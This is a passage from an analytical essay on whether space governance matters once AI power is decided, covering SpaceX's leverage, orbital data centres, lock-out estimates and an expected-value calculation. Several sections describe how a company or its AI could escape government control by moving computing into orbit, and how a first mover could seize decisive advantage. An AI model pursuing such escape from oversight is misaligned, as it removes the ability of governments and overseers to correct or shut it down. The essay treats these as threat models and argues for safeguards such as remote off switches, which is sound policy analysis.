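The government should probably start with the contracts, because its power as a customer is shrinking. Starlink made a profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025, as much as NASA's budget for space operations. A government director on SpaceX's board could find out what the company was planning, but couldn't outvote a founder with 82.4% of the votes. Backup launchers would help most in a dispute, since they would let the government carry out a threat to take its business elsewhere.

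Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but think the mechanism works without them. The difference matters more than they allow. The East India Company had an army and collected taxes in Bengal, and orders from London took months to arrive. SpaceX launches from Florida, Texas and California, where officials could close its launch pads within a day. A company with mines and factories in space that could expand without supplies from Earth would be much more like the East India Company. Britain could correct its mistake in 1858 because it was still stronger than the company, but a government would not have that advantage over a company with a decisive lead.

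### Whether space could decide who leads in AI

Access to space could also help decide who has power over AI. SpaceX tells investors in *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), an earlier version of the prospectus, that its reusable rockets and satellite factories can put huge amounts of AI computing into orbit quickly and cheaply. Futurum Group, a technology analyst firm, predicts in *SpaceX S-1* that SpaceX will have a monopoly on orbital computing if its Starship rocket brings launch costs below $100 per kilogram. The average in 2025 was just under $4,000.

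Leicht thinks politics is as strong a reason as energy to put data centres in orbit. A solar panel in the right orbit produces about four times as much energy as it would on the ground, and a factory can build satellites on a steady schedule. On Earth, developers are running out of good sites, and local opposition is growing. A town, state or country that controls a data centre's electricity can also make its owner follow local AI policy. The owner escapes most of that pressure if the data centre is in orbit.

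Control would then pass to the FAA, the FCC and a few launch sites. One of these is Starbase, a Texas town of about 500 residents whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. The American government would keep its legal authority over the satellites but could no longer send in troops or cut the power. If a company or its AI stopped obeying, Leicht thinks the government would have few options between a court order and shooting the satellites down. Leicht therefore wants governments to require a remote off switch before much computing is launched into orbit.

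They could also refuse to license replacement satellites, but this would work slowly. If satellites last five years and the owner replaces them at a steady rate, half of the computing capacity would still be running two and a half years after the last launch. An AI company close to superintelligence might reach it in far less time.

Whether any of this happens depends on engineering that nobody has yet done at scale. Leicht lists launch costs, cooling, fast links between satellites, and repairs, which are nearly impossible in orbit. Cooling is hard because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator that gives off P watts from both sides needs an area of at least

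P / 2σT⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A 100-kilowatt satellite needs at least 74 square metres at 57°C, or 34 at 127°C, before allowing for heat from the Sun and Earth. That doesn't look impossible for Starmind's satellites, which will measure 70 to 75 metres according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. But a gigawatt would need three-quarters of a square kilometre of radiators at the lower temperature, and the owner has to pay to launch all of it.

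LaRivee and Petit estimate that orbital data centres could cost seven to ten times as much as those on the ground. SpaceX might cut the extra cost by more than half by using computing capacity on its Starlink satellites, but orbital data centres could still be several times as expensive. SpaceX warned investors that its plans relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Companies must list such risks before selling shares, so the warning is weaker evidence than an independent cost estimate.

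Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that rockets will decide the AI race. SpaceX hopes to start in 2028, Leicht imagines heavy launch traffic in 2031, and the licence requires only one satellite by 2033. Any company or country that pulls decisively ahead in AI before then will have done so with computers on the ground. Orbital computing could matter a great deal if the race lasts longer, or if local opposition stops new data centres on Earth.

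In that case SpaceX wouldn't need the best AI to influence the outcome. It could charge AI companies for launches or refuse to launch for some of them. So far it has preferred to sell, launching satellites for Amazon and renting computers to Anthropic. A rule that made launch companies serve all customers on equal terms could affect who leads in AI. AI power would then be partly a result of space policy, even though this wouldn't be an independent effect of space rules. People who make the downstream claim tend to overlook this.

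### From a licensed company to a dominant one

SpaceX applied for Starmind in January 2026 and waited ten months for approval. Its wait doesn't show how it would behave with a decisive lead, because the government could have stopped its rockets at any time. A company that obeys when it would almost certainly be caught and punished might not obey when nobody can punish it. Disobedience would be stronger evidence, because if a company broke important rules while a government could still punish it, there would be little reason to expect it to follow them once the government no longer could.

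Today's companies offer better evidence about governments. In the earlier example of a grab for the Sun's output, the leader goes ahead if the chance of effective intervention is below about 41%. That chance depends on whether governments are both willing and able to act. Suppose Washington would succeed 95% of the time if it tried to stop a company, but is only 30% likely to try because it fears falling behind China. The chance of effective intervention is then about 29%, so the company goes ahead even though the government could probably stop it if it tried.

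Governments may also lose the ability to restrain companies that no longer depend on launches from Earth. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it intends to build a mass driver on the Moon, a machine that would use electromagnets to throw cargo into space without rockets. Under Article VI the company would still need American authorisation to use it, but the FAA could no longer enforce a refusal by keeping a rocket on the ground.

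## Expert estimates and a calculation of how much space rules matter

No published survey or forecasting tournament appears to have asked how much space rules would change who gets space resources if the distribution of AI power stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists comes closest, but it asked about AI progress and growth. A few people who work on the subject have given their judgments, some with numbers.

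### Whether the contest ends on Earth

Jordan Stone's figures of about 70% for the contest for Earth and 30% for the contest for the Solar System are subjective probabilities, not results from a model or data set. Davidson suspects that growth on Earth would be enough for dominance but gives no probability. Kokotajlo went further in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's growth model, and thought that even a small nation could easily outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The condition about attacks and embargoes makes this partly a forecast of what other governments would tolerate.

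The newest figures come from *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), by Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, which is listed among Forethought's publications. It covers two ways of excluding rivals. In a soft lock-out, the first mover occupies scarce assets, such as useful bands of orbit or the best sites on the Moon. In a hard lock-out, it uses force, for example with orbital interceptors that destroy rockets at launch. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate a chance of about 85% that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, with lock-out adding a little to it, and a chance of about 5% of a decisive strategic advantage.

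These figures are less alarming than Stone's earlier scenario, in which one or two mining companies with a five-year lead end up controlling the Sun's energy. They don't contradict the 30%, because the contest for the Solar System could shape the future without producing an outright winner. If the figures are right, they support the independent-lever view. Rivals that can still recover have something to bargain with, and licensing rules can address a soft lock-out because somebody has to allocate the orbits and lunar sites.

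Parrack and Davidson discussed the same subject in a podcast in November 2026. According to the summary in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American spacecraft, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to break nuclear deterrence from space but choose not to use it.

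That is a forecast of restraint by a very powerful state, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the downstream claim. But a government may hold back because it fears nuclear war, and taking an asteroid is much less risky. Parrack and Davidson also discussed how American dominance in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race ever happened. It would do so by changing what each side could expect without a deal.

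### Whether the work is worth doing

80,000 Hours ranks space governance below AI and labels it "sometimes recommended". The ranking combines a problem's scale, how many people already work on it and how easy progress is, so a low rank doesn't imply a small effect. 80,000 Hours thinks good early foundations for space governance could be enormously valuable if they last. But it knows of few good opportunities to lay them, and it expects powerful countries and companies to follow their existing interests.

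Moorhouse gave a more recent view in April 2026, when answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum during an event announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). A reader objected that treaties won't matter if any great power has a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding international treaties to hold, but said the main case for studying space doesn't depend on them, because orbital data centres might affect the development of AI, satellites help to keep the peace, and some policies don't require a treaty. Moorhouse did not think space governance should be the next big cause for effective altruists.

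This is a substantial concession from someone who has argued for early work on space. But it doesn't apply to every rule, since a condition in an American launch licence needs no international agreement.

Few people work on these questions with the distant future in mind. 80,000 Hours counted fewer than five such researchers, out of 400 to 500 people in space governance. Stone later estimated that the work amounted to about three full-time jobs. Stone and Chase Hamilton have since announced that they are setting up a space governance organisation that will grow out of Forethought. They plan to study orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI to analyse space surveillance data. They also want to influence the field of space policy.

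Stone's argument for a separate organisation is that its audience would know a lot about space but little about AI, whereas Forethought's audience knows more about AI than space. Stone also expected Forethought to do less work on space after a six-month research sprint. Forethought published the lock-out study, the main later output under Stone's name, and its *Jordan Stone* page lists Stone as a visiting scholar.

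Almost all of these judgments come from people connected to Forethought. Stone, Parrack, Moorhouse, Davidson and MacAskill have all worked at or with it, and the 80,000 Hours ranking comes from a profile that Moorhouse wrote. Five similar opinions from this group are much weaker evidence than five from people who had never met. Moorhouse reports a lot of disagreement inside Forethought, but also worries that its researchers share assumptions that outsiders find hard to pin down.

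### Rules that start later or expire

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives no probability but suggests restrictions on taking space resources that would begin only under set conditions. They might begin, for example, at the start of an intelligence explosion (very fast AI progress driven by AI that does the research) or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The restrictions could be bans, a requirement for multilateral approval, non-binding agreements or just norms.

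A conditional rule places little burden on anyone today, so governments may find it easier to accept. It also partly addresses the worry about acting too early, since it leaves space companies alone if the expected explosion never comes. But the wording of the trigger matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040, which would be nearly 1% of today's world output of roughly $115 trillion. If satellite television and navigation count as part of the space economy, the rule could come close to taking effect before asteroid mining begins.

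A trigger of 1% may also leave little time. If Earth's economy stays constant, a space economy that starts at 1% of its size has to double between six and seven times to match it. That takes about four and a half years if the space economy doubles every eight months, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. In the faster case, inspectors would have to be ready before the trigger.

MacAskill also favours temporary laws, which could last for a fixed time, such as 20 years, or until the world's computers had done a certain amount of computation. A law with a computation limit would expire sooner if AI sped up, giving lawmakers an earlier chance to correct a mistake. By contrast, a 20-year agreement signed in 2027 would lapse in 2047, in the middle of the 2035 to 2060 period when Stone expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin.

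In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a convention to deal with the problems of an intelligence explosion. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties, including on newly accessible resources in space. Governments would agree in advance on when to meet and who may attend, then settle the treaties' content once they know more. Ezell expected similar procedures to outlast specific regulations. But the delegates would have to finish before one country gained an irreversible lead, and the leading country would have the least reason to pause.

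### A calculation

A short calculation can show where these people disagree. It is not taken from any of them, and its inputs are illustrative. The expected effect of early space rules is

(1 − d) × r × e + d × w

- d is the chance that the contest on Earth settles who holds power before large-scale expansion into space.
- r is the chance that an early rule survives until the expansion begins, and so escapes washout.
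- e is the share of space resources that a surviving rule moves from one owner to another if power is divided.
- w is the share that early rules move if somebody has already won. It is an average over every kind of winner, and it already allows for rules that don't survive.

Stone's estimate suggests a d of 0.7, although the share of the future that depends on Earth isn't exactly the chance that somebody wins there. Let r be 0.2, since even Moorhouse and Ezell doubt that much early work would last. Let e be 0.3, which is about two-thirds of what a rule on starting dates achieved in the example of two rival Dyson swarms. Let w be 0.01. Early rules would have that effect if one in five survived and one winner in ten gave up half of the resources to comply. The result is

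0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.018 + 0.007 = 0.025

Early rules would therefore move 2.5% of space resources on average. That share of the Sun's output is about 55 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time with the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Share of resources moved |
|---|---|---|
| d, chance that power is settled on Earth | 0.95 to 0.4 | 1.3% to 4.0% |
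| r, chance that a rule survives | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.2% to 5.2% |
| e, effect if power is divided | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.3% to 3.7% |
| w, effect on a settled winner | 0 to 0.1 | 1.8% to 8.8% |

Over these ranges, the chance that AI power settles the matter on Earth matters less than whether rules survive or whether a winner would follow them, though it gets most of the attention in this debate. Believing that AI power usually decides does not determine how much space rules matter. Suppose one person puts d at 0.7 and r at 0.5, and another puts d at 0.6 and r at 0.05. The first is more confident that AI power will decide, yet should expect early rules to move 5.2% of the resources, compared with 1.2% for the second.

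The strong form of the downstream claim sets both e and w to zero, so the result is zero whatever the other inputs are. The conditional form sets only w to zero, which still leaves 1.8%. The modest form is compatible with every figure in the table, provided that changes in AI power have a larger effect.

For someone who is nearly certain that there will be a single winner, w is the most important number to estimate. When d is 0.95, about three-quarters of the effect comes from the small chance that a winner follows a rule. If w were larger than r × e, which is 0.06 here, space rules would matter more as a single winner became more likely. The value of w could be that high if law-following AI worked, or if the winner were a ruler open to advice.

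But w is an average over very different winners. If only a dominant state would respond to a rule, and such states account for 0.2 of the 0.7, early rules would have to move 3.5% of the resources in those cases to give the same average.

The inputs also depend on one another. States readily keep rules that require little of them, so a rule with a high r will often have a low e. When power is divided, a mild rule that has a 50% chance of surviving and moves 5% of the resources contributes 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. A demanding rule that moves half of the resources contributes more if its chance of surviving is above 5%.

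### What the calculation leaves out

Space rules could change d itself. Ezell thought regulations made before AGI might matter because they affect power dynamics before it arrives. Rules about orbital data centres or interceptors are plausible examples, as are MacAskill's limits on taking resources.

This effect could be as large as everything in the calculation. Suppose a winner would take all of space, whereas a leader among rivals would take half. A rule that lowered d by five percentage points would then shift another 2.5% of the resources (0.05 × 0.5). That would make work on space rules more valuable, but it wouldn't support the independent-lever view. Some rules would instead raise d. For example, a generous mining law might give the leading AI company the assets it needed to get further ahead.

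The calculation also leaves out how much of space anyone uses. MacAskill estimates that an agreement to leave unclaimed space resources alone for now would lower the level at which an industrial explosion stops growing for lack of room by about nine orders of magnitude. Such an agreement could matter a great deal even if every party kept the same share.

The calculation also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If 60% of the movement improved the allocation and 40% made it worse, the net gain in the basic case would be only 0.5% of the resources. Rules can easily backfire, as the moratorium that ended too early did in the growth example. MacAskill expects many of the ideas in the essay to prove misguided or even harmful after further study. A higher chance of survival magnifies the harm from a bad rule as much as the benefit from a good one, so an expiry date can be worth having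 even though it lowers r.
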